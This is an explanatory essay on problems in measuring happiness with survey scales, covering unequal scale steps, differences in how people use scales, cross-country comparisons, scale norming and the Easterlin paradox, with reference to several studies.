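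This is a bigger problem for questions with few possible answers. In six of the nine areas that Bond and Lang tested, people had only three or four answers to choose from. On a scale from 0 to 10, two people who both say 6 are probably within about a point of each other. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* by collecting life satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale, and got nearly identical results. This is good evidence about the middle of the scale but weaker evidence about the ends, because a continuous scale also stops at 10, however happy someone is.

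### Replies from evidence about scale use

Plant replies that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used happiness scales very unevenly, but don't provide evidence that people do. He also cites an analysis by Kaiser and Vendrik, who found that for almost every variable of interest, reversals are either impossible or would require implausibly uneven scale use.

Plant cites three studies as evidence that the steps are equal. Andrew Oswald had people rate their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the ratings rose almost linearly with measured height. Bernard van Praag asked people to place six labels, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and they spaced the labels roughly evenly. Krueger and Schkade surveyed the same women in Texas twice, and net affect changed by similar amounts at high and low scores. Plant argues that if a step near the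 top represented far more feeling than a step near the bottom, the happiest women should have seemed much steadier than the others, because an ordinary change in mood would hardly have moved their scores.

Only the Texan study is about feelings, and it supports equal steps only if the moods of happy and unhappy people really do vary by the same amount. The labels show how people match words to numbers, which could be even while the match between numbers and feelings is not. Still, it would be odd for people to use even steps for height and wildly uneven ones for happiness. (Plant also thinks equal steps are the sensible choice for anyone who wants to be understood.)

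Plant is less convincing when he argues against treating answers as merely ordinal. He says that if we knew only the order of each person's own answers, we would have to think that someone who answers 2 is as likely as not to be happier than someone who answers 9, which nobody believes. But Bond and Lang's main argument doesn't imply this, because it assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds, so the person who answers 9 is happier. Bond and Lang deny only that such comparisons are enough to show which group has the higher average.

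They also say their argument would hold even if surveys measured happiness perfectly, provided that happiness itself can only be ranked, not measured in amounts. No study of how people use scales could answer this argument. Hedonists, however, already assume that feelings come in amounts, so their open question is how those amounts relate to the numbers people report.

Researchers have also compared people's ratings with what they do. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Kaiser and Oswald found a nearly linear relationship between people's satisfaction with their jobs, homes and health and how likely they are to later act to get out of those situations. Bond and Lang object to this general strategy because the result may depend on which outcome is used. A scale whose steps are equal when compared with rates of leaving a job could be very uneven when compared with suicide rates.

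### What response times add

How long people take to answer may also be informative. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, start from the chronometric effect, which is that people decide faster the further they are from the point where they would change their answer. Someone who is delighted with life says "happy" at once, while someone who is only just on the happy side hesitates. Response times can therefore provide information about differences between people who give the same answer.

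Liu and Netzer confirmed the effect in an online experiment. People answered a question and then a follow-up that offered more extreme answers, such as "very happy" or "very unhappy". Those who chose a more extreme answer had responded faster to the original question. But that choice explained only about half a percent of the variation in response times, so the method needs large samples and reveals very little about any one person.

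Liu and Netzer also worked out how researchers could use response times to test assumptions such as the bell curve. This weakens Bond and Lang's claim that the data give little or no guidance on which version of the happiness scale to use. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the method to test whether extra income adds less happiness the richer people are. Economists have argued about this since before Robbins, and Benkert and colleagues say nobody had established it empirically.

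Comparing two groups this way works only if hesitation depends on distance from the threshold in the same way in both. Older people, for example, may read more slowly than younger people without being less sure of their answers. Converting response times into amounts of happiness would also require knowing how quickly hesitation decreases with distance from the threshold.

### Putting a number on unequal steps

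Kaiser and Lepinteur start from the idea that slightly uneven scales are more plausible than very uneven ones. They measure how uneven a scale is by the sizes of its steps, or gaps, and call the result the cost of departing from equal steps:

*C* = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation of the gaps

One measure of how unequal the steps are is the standard deviation of their sizes divided by the largest value it could take. The measure is 0 if the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. For a scale of length 1 with *K* possible answers, the largest possible standard deviation is √(*K* − 2) / (*K* − 1), which is 0.3 for a scale from 0 to 10. The measure is about 0.25 for the square-root scale in the opening example, and would be about 0.89 for a happiness scale that worked like the Richter scale.

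To find out how unequal the steps could realistically be, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026. Respondents first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number, with only the two ends fixed, and moved the sliders until the distances between the numbers matched how they had understood the scale when answering.

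The sliders started in random positions, so that people who did nothing would not seem to have chosen equal steps. Everyone had to spend at least a minute on the task and pass a test in which they reproduced an uneven scale, with a larger gap between 3 and 4 than between 7 and 8. Kaiser and Lepinteur then corrected for people who had moved the sliders only part of the way. They asked people whose steps were nearly equal whether they had meant them to be exactly equal.

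The average cost was 0.174, and handling the data in other ways gave averages between about 0.15 and 0.20. Around 36% of people said they wanted equal steps, roughly another third had costs below 0.2, and very few had costs above 0.5. Age, sex, income and other characteristics explained hardly any of the differences between people, although those with more education used steps that were slightly closer to equal.

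Other methods gave similar results:

| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Telling a random group to treat the steps as equal, then comparing their answers with everyone else's | 0.12 |
| Asking people directly how big each gap is | 0.12 |
| Comparing ratings of height with actual height | 0.14 |
| Comparing ratings of weight with actual weight | 0.17 to 0.24 |

This is much better evidence than anyone had when Bond and Lang wrote. But in the slider task, people may space 3, 4 and 5 evenly because the numbers themselves are evenly spaced, even if they didn't use them that way when rating their feelings. The comparisons with height and weight avoid this problem, but they concern bodies rather than feelings.

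The typical individual cost of 0.17 may be too pessimistic for national averages. If one person has a wide gap between 2 and 3 and another has a wide gap between 7 and 8, the distortions partly cancel when we average their answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness varied from person to person with little pattern, so a population's average scale could be closer to linear than most individuals' scales.

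### Re-analysing the published research

Kaiser and Lepinteur then checked how much of the economics of wellbeing depends on assuming equal steps. They looked for every study in the top 30 economics journals between January 2010 and May 2025 that tried to explain individuals' life satisfaction or a similar measure. They found 97 and could reproduce 73, which contained 28,522 estimates of how wellbeing varies with things like income, health or marriage. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven scale that would turn a positive relationship negative, or the reverse.

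If the steps on the scale could be any size, about 60% of the estimates could change sign. About 25% could do so with a plausible amount of unevenness, a score of 0.15 to 0.20 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure. When they measured unevenness in two other ways, the share was 28% and 30%.

The problem for the literature is smaller than these figures suggest. Four fifths of the estimates were for control variables that the original papers never printed, and many were close to zero, so a small change could reverse their sign. Among the results the papers discussed that were statistically significant at the 5% level, almost none changed sign on a plausible scale. The search also picked the most damaging scale for each estimate separately, so 25% is not the share of results that would be wrong if people used any one scale.

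In the opening example, a slightly uneven scale is enough to remove B's lead. Using Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, the least uneven scale that does so makes each step between 2 and 5 worth about 1.16 points and each step between 5 and 9 worth about 0.87. By their measure, its departure from equal steps is only 0.04, far less than that of the square root. B's lead was small compared with the differences within the group, which is typical of estimates that reverse easily.

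Results lost statistical significance more easily than they changed direction. About 85% of results with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance on a plausible scale, while 95% of those with *p*-values below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the step sizes. Results from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, also tended to be harder to reverse.

The same problem affects survey measures other than happiness. In the five leading economics journals, 41% of wellbeing estimates could change sign if the steps on the scale were spaced differently, compared with 58% for trust, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences. Economists who reject happiness data for this reason should be just as wary of survey data on trust.

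Bond and Lang could reverse almost any result, but 40% of these estimates could not change sign, mainly because Kaiser and Lepinteur change only the distances between answers and treat everyone who gives the same answer as equally satisfied. Bond and Lang's bell curves also allow satisfaction to differ among people who give the same answer. The signs of the 40% are therefore reliable only if those differences are small, which the test with the continuous scale suggests they are.

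### Why trade-offs are less secure than directions

Suppose a survey has only three answers, 0, 1 and 2. Losing a job lowers the share of people who answer 1 or 2 by 20 percentage points and the share who answer 2 by 10 points. Doubling someone's income raises these shares by 4 and 8 points. The effect on wellbeing is the change in the first share times the size of the step from 0 to 1, plus the change in the second share times the size of the step from 1 to 2.

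| Lower step, upper step | Losing a job | Doubling income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −0.30 | +0.12 | 2.5 |
| 1.2, 0.8 | −0.32 | +0.11 | 2.9 |
| 0.8, 1.2 | −0.28 | +0.13 | 2.2 |

Losing a job lowers both shares, so it lowers measured wellbeing whatever the step sizes. But unemployment has more effect at the bottom of the scale and income more at the top, so the ratio between their effects depends on which step is bigger. Losing a job lowers measured wellbeing by 0.2 on both uneven scales in the table. With more extreme steps, the ratio could range from 1.25 to 5.

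Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same pattern in nine studies that covered both unemployment and household income. If the steps are assumed to be equal, unemployment lowered wellbeing by 0.39 standard deviations on average, and a one-unit rise in log income, which means multiplying income by about 2.7, raised it by 0.16. The effect of unemployment was therefore roughly two and a half times as large. On plausible scales this ratio ranged from about 2 to 5, and with no limit on how unequal the steps could be, it ranged from about 1 to 10.

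The differences are large when expressed in money. Kaiser and Lepinteur used 1.2 million American answers to the ladder question from 2008 to 2017 to calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone with an income of $54,000, it was about $226,000 a year if the steps were equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 if they departed from equality by up to 0.2 on the study's "cost" measure. No scale could reverse the sign of the estimated effect of either unemployment or income.

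A utilitarian needs to know these ratios because most decisions involve giving up one good thing for another, and knowing that both are good doesn't settle which does more good. Suppose a government can either find work for 100 unemployed people or multiply the incomes of 300 other people by 2.7. If unemployment matters twice as much as the rise in income, the 100 jobs do as much good as 200 income rises, so the government should raise the 300 incomes. It should provide the jobs if unemployment matters five times as much, because they then do as much good as 500 income rises.

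WELLBYs have the same weakness, because moving someone from 2 to 3 for a year counts as much as moving someone else from 8 to 9. A policy that helps many people by a large amount may be the better choice on any plausible scale. But when two policies have similar totals and help people at different points on the scale, we can't tell from the totals which is better.

### What unequal steps would mean for ethics

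Philosophers also assign numbers to wellbeing, usually in imaginary cases. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that nobody is justified in believing without evidence that such scales are linear, and that this affects arguments about utilitarianism.

Wodak gives three reasons to doubt that the steps are equal. Treating the scale as ordinal requires weaker assumptions about feelings, so it is more cautious. People also tend to use scales closer to logarithmic than linear when they report sensations such as loudness, where the strongest tolerable sound has about ten million times the pressure of the faintest audible one. Finally, the range from indifference to agony is also vast, so people may compress it in the same way.

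The third reason is what Wodak calls the representational fallacy. Numerals are evenly spaced, so people assume that whatever they represent is evenly spaced too. They would believe this whether or not it was true, so their belief is not evidence for it. The same fallacy could affect the people who moved Kaiser and Lepinteur's sliders.

Those results, which came out after Wodak wrote, count against a strongly logarithmic scale for life satisfaction. Even a scale on which each step was twice as big as the one before would differ from equal steps by about 0.5, and very few respondents were that far off. But the sliders covered life satisfaction, not pain. A compressed scale seems most likely for agony, which matters a great deal to a hedonic total.

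Wodak shows what is at stake in ethics with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. In one outcome, two equally large groups each have a wellbeing of 50. In a second outcome, one group has 10 and the other has 90. The totals are the same, so a utilitarian should be indifferent, yet most people prefer the equal outcome. Philosophers have used such cases to support prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are.

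But suppose readers imagine a scale on which 10 stands for 5 units of actual wellbeing, 50 stands for 65, and 90 stands for 83.75. The equal outcome then contains 130 units and the unequal one 88.75, so a utilitarian would prefer the equal outcome too. Readers who prefer it might be responding only to the larger total they have imagined.

Crisp explicitly tells readers to treat the units like ordinary numbers. Wodak replies that people's intuitions depend on what they imagine, which can differ from what the author stipulates. In a case from the economist Amartya Sen, a policeman tortures a cheerful man, and Sen stipulates that the policeman gains 3 units while his victim loses only 2. Few readers can picture torture that does more good than harm. The mismatch is obvious in that case, but readers might miss it in Crisp's example because 50 + 50 so plainly equals 10 + 90.

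Wodak raises the same doubt about whether Kahneman's peak-end rule shows a bias in how people judge experiences. The cold-water experiment is fairly safe from this objection, because the long trial was the short one with more pain added, so it was worse whatever the size of the steps on the pain scale.

Unequal steps also make it hard to tell utilitarianism from prioritarianism in survey data. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the differences among unhappy people has the same effect on the results as giving those people more weight. One official might favour raising someone from 2 to 3 over raising someone else from 7 to 8 because he thinks the lower step is a larger amount of wellbeing. Another might think the amounts are equal but that the worse-off person's gain matters more. They could make identical recommendations, and no set of survey answers could show which of them was right.

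## Whether a seven means the same for everyone

Two people can use scales with equal steps and still mean different things by a 7. Suppose Maya's scale runs from the worst to the best she has ever felt, while Tom's runs from the worst to the best he thinks any human being could feel. One step on her scale then covers a smaller range of feeling than one step on his.

The meaning of a 7 can differ between individuals, between cultures and over time. Individual differences mostly cancel out in a national average, but a way of using the scale that a whole country shares does not, and neither does a gradual change in what its people mean by 7.

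### Why people might choose the same end points

Plant thinks people will arrive at roughly the same scale if they want to be understood. His argument goes like this:

1. People who answer a survey want to convey accurately how they feel.
2. The question doesn't explain exactly what 0 and 10 stand for, so they look for a meaning that other people are likely to choose too.
3. The natural choice is the worst and the best that people realistically feel, with equal steps in between.
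4. If everyone makes this choice, everyone means the same by 7.

In the same way, two friends who agree to meet in Paris but forget to say where might both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it.

The argument shows what a cooperative respondent has reason to do, but several of its premises are empirical. Some people may just want to finish the interview. There may be no single obvious pair of end points, since "the best I have ever felt" and "the best anyone feels" are both natural choices for the top. People also have different ideas of the extremes. Someone who has never been in severe pain may not realise how far down the scale should go. The ladder question makes the third step especially doubtful because it asks about the best possible life "for you", so a person with few prospects could be near the top.

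Plant also reviewed the evidence and concluded that any departures from a shared, evenly spaced scale are too small to change many practical conclusions. A year earlier, Samuelsson and colleagues, including Plant, had called the evidence "critically scarce", and their own pilot study had only 128 respondents.

### Rating the darkness of a circle

If Maya answers 8 and Tom answers 6, she may be happier, or she may just prefer higher numbers. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by also asking what they call calibration questions, in which people rate things that are the same for everyone.

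Half of the calibration questions were visual. People rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, and how large a region was on a map of an invented continent. The others were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that respondents rated as if it were their own. These covered memory, access to information and crime in the neighbourhood. When two people rate the same grey circle 50 and 70, the difference comes from the raters.

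In the main sample, 3,358 American online workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about wellbeing. People who gave higher ratings to the visual questions, such as how dark a circle was, also tended to rate their own lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but a circle's darkness has nothing to do with wellbeing, so wellbeing scores must partly reflect how people use the scale. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes.

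Benjamin and colleagues found that they could describe most of these habits with two numbers per person. The *shifter* is how high or low someone's ratings are in general, and the *stretcher* is how widely they spread them out. In simplified form,

answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common score − 60) + error

where the common score is the average rating that all respondents would give to the same state. An average person has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1. The standard deviations were about 7.9 points for the shifter and 0.29 for the stretcher.

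Suppose Maya is one standard deviation above average on both, Tom is one below on both, and the average respondent would rate either life at 70. Ignoring error, Maya answers 60 + 7.9 + 1.29 × 10, or about 81. Tom answers 60 − 7.9 + 0.71 × 10, or about 59. Their answers are 22 points apart, although their lives are equally good on the common scale.

Even 18 calibration questions are too few to correct one person's score reliably, so Benjamin and colleagues corrected comparisons between groups. They used each person's calibration answers to predict how that person would rate something of average height on the scale. If married people's predicted ratings are 1.6 points higher than other people's, then 1.6 points of the difference between the two groups' wellbeing scores comes from how they use the scale.

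### Which group comparisons change

The table shows some results before and after this correction. Each figure is a difference in points out of 100, with people's other characteristics held equal. A higher score for freedom from anxiety means less anxiety.

| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | Freedom from anxiety, raw | Freedom from anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
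| Married | +9.7 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| One unit more log income | +5.1 | +5.1 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| College degree | +2.1 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| One step more religious attendance | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

The correction doesn't reverse any of these differences, and it changes those in life satisfaction only slightly. It changes the anxiety results more. Never attending religious services and attending more than once a week are five steps apart, so the raw scores put the most frequent attenders 9 points ahead of people who never go. The correction reduces the gap to 4.5 points.

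The correction matters more for anxiety than for life satisfaction because of where the average answers fall. Different groups gave similar ratings to calibration questions that averaged near 70, but their ratings diverged on questions that averaged near 55. Average life satisfaction was about 67, and average freedom from anxiety was 54. This is a problem for hedonists because the question about a feeling needed more correction than the question about life as a whole.

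Differences in scale use also make wellbeing look more unequal than it is. Correcting for these differences and for random error reduced the variance of life satisfaction by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error, so differences in scale use explain only about an eighth of the original variance.

Benjamin and colleagues tested their correction method on height and weight. People rated their height from 0 to 100 and also reported it in feet and inches. If everyone used the scale the same way and made no errors, the standardised relationship between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The correction therefore removes real distortion in the ratings, at least when people rate their bodies.

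Neither kind of calibration question is ideal for feelings. People who rate a circle all see much the same thing, but they may use numbers differently for circles and for their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all topics, so a correction based on unrelated questions is incomplete. Vignettes are closer to the topic, but they leave gaps that people may fill with details from their own lives.

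Vignettes also raise a problem for hedonists in particular. Suppose Maya and Tom imagine the same lonely life, and Maya rates it lower because she would suffer more. The method counts this as a difference in scale use, although it is a difference in feeling. More generally, the correction puts everyone on the average respondent's scale but can't show how much one person feels compared with another, so it doesn't answer Robbins's objection.

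### A larger sample and a bigger correction

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the study in November 2025. In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), Caspar Kaiser calls the method "a major methodological innovation" but wants it tested in other countries and in traditional surveys. He thinks the most important result is that the life satisfaction comparisons changed little, which would be good news for the field. Alberto Prati calls the paper extraordinary but worries that a large survey might have room for only two or three calibration questions. It isn't clear how well the correction works with so few.

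The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) describes the results Benjamin presented in March 2026 from a revised version. The new data came from about 10,000 people in the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. They answered three vignettes about life satisfaction and three visual questions.

| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected |
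|---|---|---|
| Married | +5.21 | +5.47 |
| Unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 |
| One unit more log income | +3.65 | +5.93 |

After this correction, the estimated benefit of income rose by more than 60%, whereas it had hardly changed in the earlier sample. Kaiser's reassuring result is therefore less secure than it seemed. The new sample is more representative, and the correction used vignettes about life satisfaction itself, so it could detect habits in how people answer that particular question.

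The correction could also pick up biases in the vignettes, but the most obvious bias would reduce the estimated benefit of income. If rich people imagined themselves still rich in the life described, they would rate it higher than poor people did. The correction instead increased the estimate, because richer people rated the same described lives lower. Perhaps they have higher standards for what counts as a 7, or perhaps they would really be less satisfied with those lives because they are used to better ones.

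Ori Heffetz, one of the researchers, told the workshop that the correction could change how much money is equivalent to having a job by a factor of five. The figures in the table imply a much smaller change. If log income means the natural logarithm, an unemployed person would need about 4.9 times their income to make up for not having a job based on the raw scores, and about 3.4 times after correction. The fivefold figure presumably comes from a different calculation.

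### People who use only 0, 5 and 10

A shifter and a stretcher can't describe how someone answers if they ignore most of the scale. In *The econometrics of happiness*, Barrington-Leigh (2024) points out that to answer the life satisfaction question, people have to decide what matters in life, recall how things are going, weigh it all up and turn the result into a number. Some people, especially those with less education, simplify the last step by considering only the bottom, middle and top of the scale, which Barrington-Leigh calls focal value rounding.

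Suppose someone would answer 7 on the full scale but rounds to the nearest of 0, 5 and 10, so they say 5. If their life improves a little and their full answer becomes 8, they say 10, and an improvement of one point looks like five. Rounding also changes the order of people's answers, because a person at 8 who rounds will score higher than a person at 9 who doesn't. This may explain an odd result that Barrington-Leigh cites, in which people who rated their lives 10 were older, poorer and less educated than those who answered 9.

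Rounding makes less educated people look more satisfied than they are in countries where most people are at 8 or above, and less satisfied than they are where most people are at 6 or 7.

Barrington-Leigh built a statistical model that estimates how many people are rounding and what they would have said on the full scale. When he applied it to published research, it overturned the surprising finding that extra education did little for life satisfaction, or even reduced it, among people with similar incomes. It also overturned another study's surprising finding of high life satisfaction in a disadvantaged population. The estimated benefit of income increased, as it did in the revised study by Benjamin and colleagues. These results depend on the model, because nobody can tell from a single answer of 5 whether that person was rounding.

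### Vignettes, translation and migrants

Habits in using the scale matter more for international rankings if they differ between countries. Researchers originally developed vignettes partly for this problem. Suppose Danes rate their own lives 8 on average and Italians rate theirs 7. If Danes also rate the life described in a vignette 6 and Italians rate the same life 5, the Danes' lead may come entirely from using higher numbers.

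Vignettes can change real rankings too. In *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (2014), Viola Angelini and colleagues used them with people aged 50 and over in ten European countries and found that differences in scale use explained much of the variation between countries. But Angus Deaton has objected that people may be unable to imagine a situation very different from their own. This is a bigger problem when comparing distant countries. A description of a woman who shares two rented rooms with her parents will probably suggest different lives to readers in Copenhagen and Cairo.

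Translation can also shift the answers, if the word for "satisfied" suggests delight in one language and mere acceptance in another. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) lists translation, wording and response styles among the reasons researchers have to establish that answers are comparable before relying on them. When a scale has many questions, researchers can check whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in each language, but they can't do this with a single life satisfaction question.

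A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way regardless of the question, such as agreeing with everything or choosing the end points. In an experiment on an unrelated subject, *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), people in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The Japanese participants chose 1 or 5 for 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% in each of the other two groups.

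The average rating was 2.70 in Japan and just under 2 in Argentina and Italy, so most of the Argentinian and Italian extremes must have been 1s. Those participants may have a taste for extreme answers, which would fit the familiar idea that East Asians avoid them by comparison. But they may also just have thought that most of the descriptions didn't fit the music. Wellbeing surveys have the same ambiguity. If few people in a country answer 10, people there may be modest or they may have less to be happy about.

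Schools may help form these habits. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study which found that countries' average wellbeing scores were related to the mark pupils need to pass. People who grew up where 5 out of 10 was a pass may understand a 5 differently from people who needed a 7.

Some evidence from migrants suggests that living conditions affect scores more than inherited habits of using the scale do. The 2018 edition of the World Happiness Report found that immigrants' ladder scores were close to those of people born in the country they had moved to. If the upbringing and first language that migrants bring with them mostly determined their answers, their scores should have stayed close to those of their countries of origin. But people who migrate aren't typical of their home country, and they could also learn the local way of using the scale.

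### The same question in different surveys

If translation or culture were the only problem, a country's rank should stay the same when a different organisation asks the same question. Barrington-Leigh's *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* tests this by comparing Gallup's World Poll with the Global Flourishing Study and the World Values Survey, another large international survey. The table shows how closely the country rankings agreed, with 1 meaning an identical order.

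| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both from Gallup | 0.92 |
| Ladder from Gallup and ladder from the flourishing study | 0.80 |
| Ladder from the flourishing study and life satisfaction from the World Values Survey | 0.75 |
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both from the flourishing study | 0.59 |
| Life satisfaction from the flourishing study and from the World Values Survey | 0.56 |

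No simple explanation fits this pattern. If people understood the two questions differently, surveys that both asked about life satisfaction should agree better than surveys that asked different questions, but they agree worse. If each survey had its own consistent effect, the two questions should give similar rankings within the flourishing study, but they don't. Barrington-Leigh concludes that how people interpret or answer the questions must vary with the wording, the survey and the country all at once.

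Some countries' answers are inconsistent. In the flourishing study, Egypt is near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, although the same people answered both questions a few minutes apart. Their most common answer for life satisfaction was 10 whatever they had said on the ladder, and 14% of them said 5 on the ladder and 10 for satisfaction. In Tanzania, people who answered 0 on the ladder most often answered 0 for life satisfaction too, but nearly half as many answered 10. Focal value rounding can explain why these numbers are so common, but not why one person would choose opposite ends of the scale. Barrington-Leigh suggests that some respondents may be answering almost at random.

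The problem is much smaller in rich English-speaking countries. Average life satisfaction in the World Values Survey was at most 0.1 points above Gallup's ladder score in Canada and the United States, but 2.4 points above it in China and 3.1 in Bangladesh. The gap in Bangladesh is about half the difference between Finland's and Afghanistan's ladder scores.

Gallup's own ranking hardly changes from year to year, but a survey that repeats the same method also repeats its own distortions.

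Barrington-Leigh is more optimistic about research into what makes people satisfied. In each of the flourishing study's 22 countries, he estimated how 15 characteristics, such as income, marriage and unemployment, were related to the ladder and to life satisfaction. The two sets of estimates mostly agreed, even in Egypt. But the same people answered both questions, so if poorly educated people round their answers to both, both estimates of the effect of education will be wrong in the same way. The agreement shows that the choice of question matters little for these estimates, but both sets could still be biased.

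### When the scale moves

Researchers often follow the same people for years to avoid comparing different people. This works only if each person's use of the scale stays the same, and Benjamin and colleagues found that it can change within weeks. When people answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in stretchers had persisted, compared with only 55% of the variation in shifters.

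Slow changes in how people use the scale may matter more. The economist Mark Fabian calls it *scale norming* when people redefine the points on the scale as their lives change. A student who has never travelled may call her life an 8. Ten years later she has a good job, close friends and a much better idea of what life can offer. She feels happier than before, but she still says 8, because a 10 now stands for a better life than it used to.

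A change in the standard people use to judge their lives is easy to confuse with adaptation, in which their feelings return to where they were. Someone who becomes disabled may report low satisfaction at first and higher satisfaction later. Either they feel better, or they now judge their life by what is possible with the disability. A hedonist needs to know which, because on their view wellbeing depends only on how people feel.

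One way to check whether people's use of the scale has changed is to ask them to rate their past again. The forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives an example in which people rate their lives at 5 before receiving therapy or cash and at 5.5 afterwards, an apparent gain of 0.5 points. Looking back, they now rate their earlier lives at 3, so the gain on their new scale is 2.5 points, five times as large.

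The example assumes that people remember accurately how they felt. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (Prati and Senik, 2022) compared current and remembered life satisfaction for more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Germany. On average, people remembered being less satisfied than they had reported at the time, and they overstated how much their lives had improved. Prati and Senik interpreted this as a bias in memory.

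The same finding could be evidence of a changing scale, because

remembered score − original score = memory error + effect of the change in scale

and the survey reveals only the left-hand side. If the scale hasn't changed, the whole difference is memory error. If memory is perfect, it all comes from the scale.

Another of their results suggests that memory is at least part of the explanation. Happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had worsened. If everyone's scale had stretched in the same way, unhappy people should also have rated their past lower than they did at the time. It seems more likely that people's current feelings affect how they remember the past.

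A German survey asked people to describe their past satisfaction without using numbers. They chose which of nine pictures best matched how their satisfaction had changed over time, such as staying flat or rising and then falling. Their choices don't depend on what a 7 means to them today, though they do depend on memory. In an online discussion, *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, Plant cites Prati and Senik's comparison of these choices with people's earlier answers as evidence against large changes in how people use the scale.

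### The Easterlin paradox

A changing scale matters most for a well-known puzzle in happiness research. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but Americans hadn't become happier as their country got richer. Between 1972 and 2018, real GDP per person in the United States more than doubled, while the share of Americans who called themselves "very happy" stayed at roughly a third.

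Economists disagree about whether people generally become happier as their countries grow richer. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that life satisfaction has risen with income in many countries, by about as much as the differences between rich and poor countries would predict. They also found that the wording of the question had changed during Japan's apparently flat series, and that satisfaction had risen between those changes. Easterlin and colleagues replied that happiness rises and falls with booms and recessions, but that over ten years or more, countries with faster growth don't gain more happiness. Much of the dispute is about which countries and periods to include. Both sides accept that average happiness in the United States has stayed flat.

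Average survey answers can stay flat even when wellbeing improves. Suppose people's answers are ten times their wellbeing divided by the best wellbeing they can picture. If wellbeing stays at 30 and the best they can picture stays at 50, they answer 6 in both periods. If both double, to 60 and 100, they still answer 6, so the answers alone can't show whether wellbeing doubled or stayed the same.

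Easterlin took the answers at face value. He wrote that "Raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all", because people's material standards rise along with their incomes. But rising standards could affect the answers in two ways. They may make people enjoy what they have less, so that they feel no better than their grandparents did. Or they may change only how people use the scale, so that people who feel better than their grandparents did still give the same number.

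Even accurate life satisfaction figures could mislead hedonists. Americans may really be no more satisfied with their lives than in the 1950s, yet have less pain and more comfort because of better medicine and warmer homes. No correction to the satisfaction scale would reveal this improvement.

Prati and Claudia Senik have since used remembered satisfaction to correct the averages. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* combines the ratings Americans gave their current and past lives in old surveys. If people in one survey rated their lives at 6, and people in a later survey rated the same period at 5, the correction treats a 6 on the old scale as a 5 on the new one. With this correction, American wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with GDP, health and education.

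This is a serious alternative to Easterlin's explanation, but it depends on treating most of the gap between remembered and original scores as a change in scale, which Prati and Senik's earlier study gives reason to doubt. A small memory bias could also add up over a long period. If people always remembered their lives ten years ago as half a point worse than they were, linking surveys over five decades would produce a false improvement of 2.5 points.

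They apply the same idea to other puzzles, including why reported life satisfaction was so stable during the pandemic, why parents don't seem happier than other people, and why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction as before the war. The Ukrainian result makes it hard to believe that people never change how they use the scale. It also shows that such changes can hide losses as well as gains, since people in a country at war may come to call a day without air raids a good one.

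The Wellbeing Research Centre's *A changing wellbeing scale?* (2026) describes a talk in which Charlie Harrison presented a new model, developed with Prati, for comparing historical and current wellbeing data. The best evidence would come from calibration questions that surveys had repeated unchanged since the 1950s. Without them, the flat American averages are weak evidence that growth failed to make people happier, and correcting them does not provide strong evidence that it succeeded.

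### Lotteries and trials

Random assignment solves part of the problem. For example, researchers can test whether money makes people happier by comparing lottery winners with people who bought tickets and lost. Chance decided who won, so on average both groups contain the same mix of people who favour high numbers and people who favour low ones. This makes the comparison much better than one between rich and poor people, who may use the scale differently. *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (Goff, 2022) uses this example and cites a Swedish study in which winners were still more satisfied than losers many years later.

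The comparison works only if winning doesn't change how people use the scale. Winners may move to a richer neighbourhood, see how their new neighbours live and start to judge their own lives by a higher standard. Their scores would then understate how much better they feel. Therapy could change how people describe their feelings as well as the feelings themselves. People who have received help may also give higher scores to please the researchers. At the Unjournal workshop, Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, said that this and scale use were his main worries. Random assignment doesn't remove any of these effects, because they occur after the assignment and only in the group that got the treatment.

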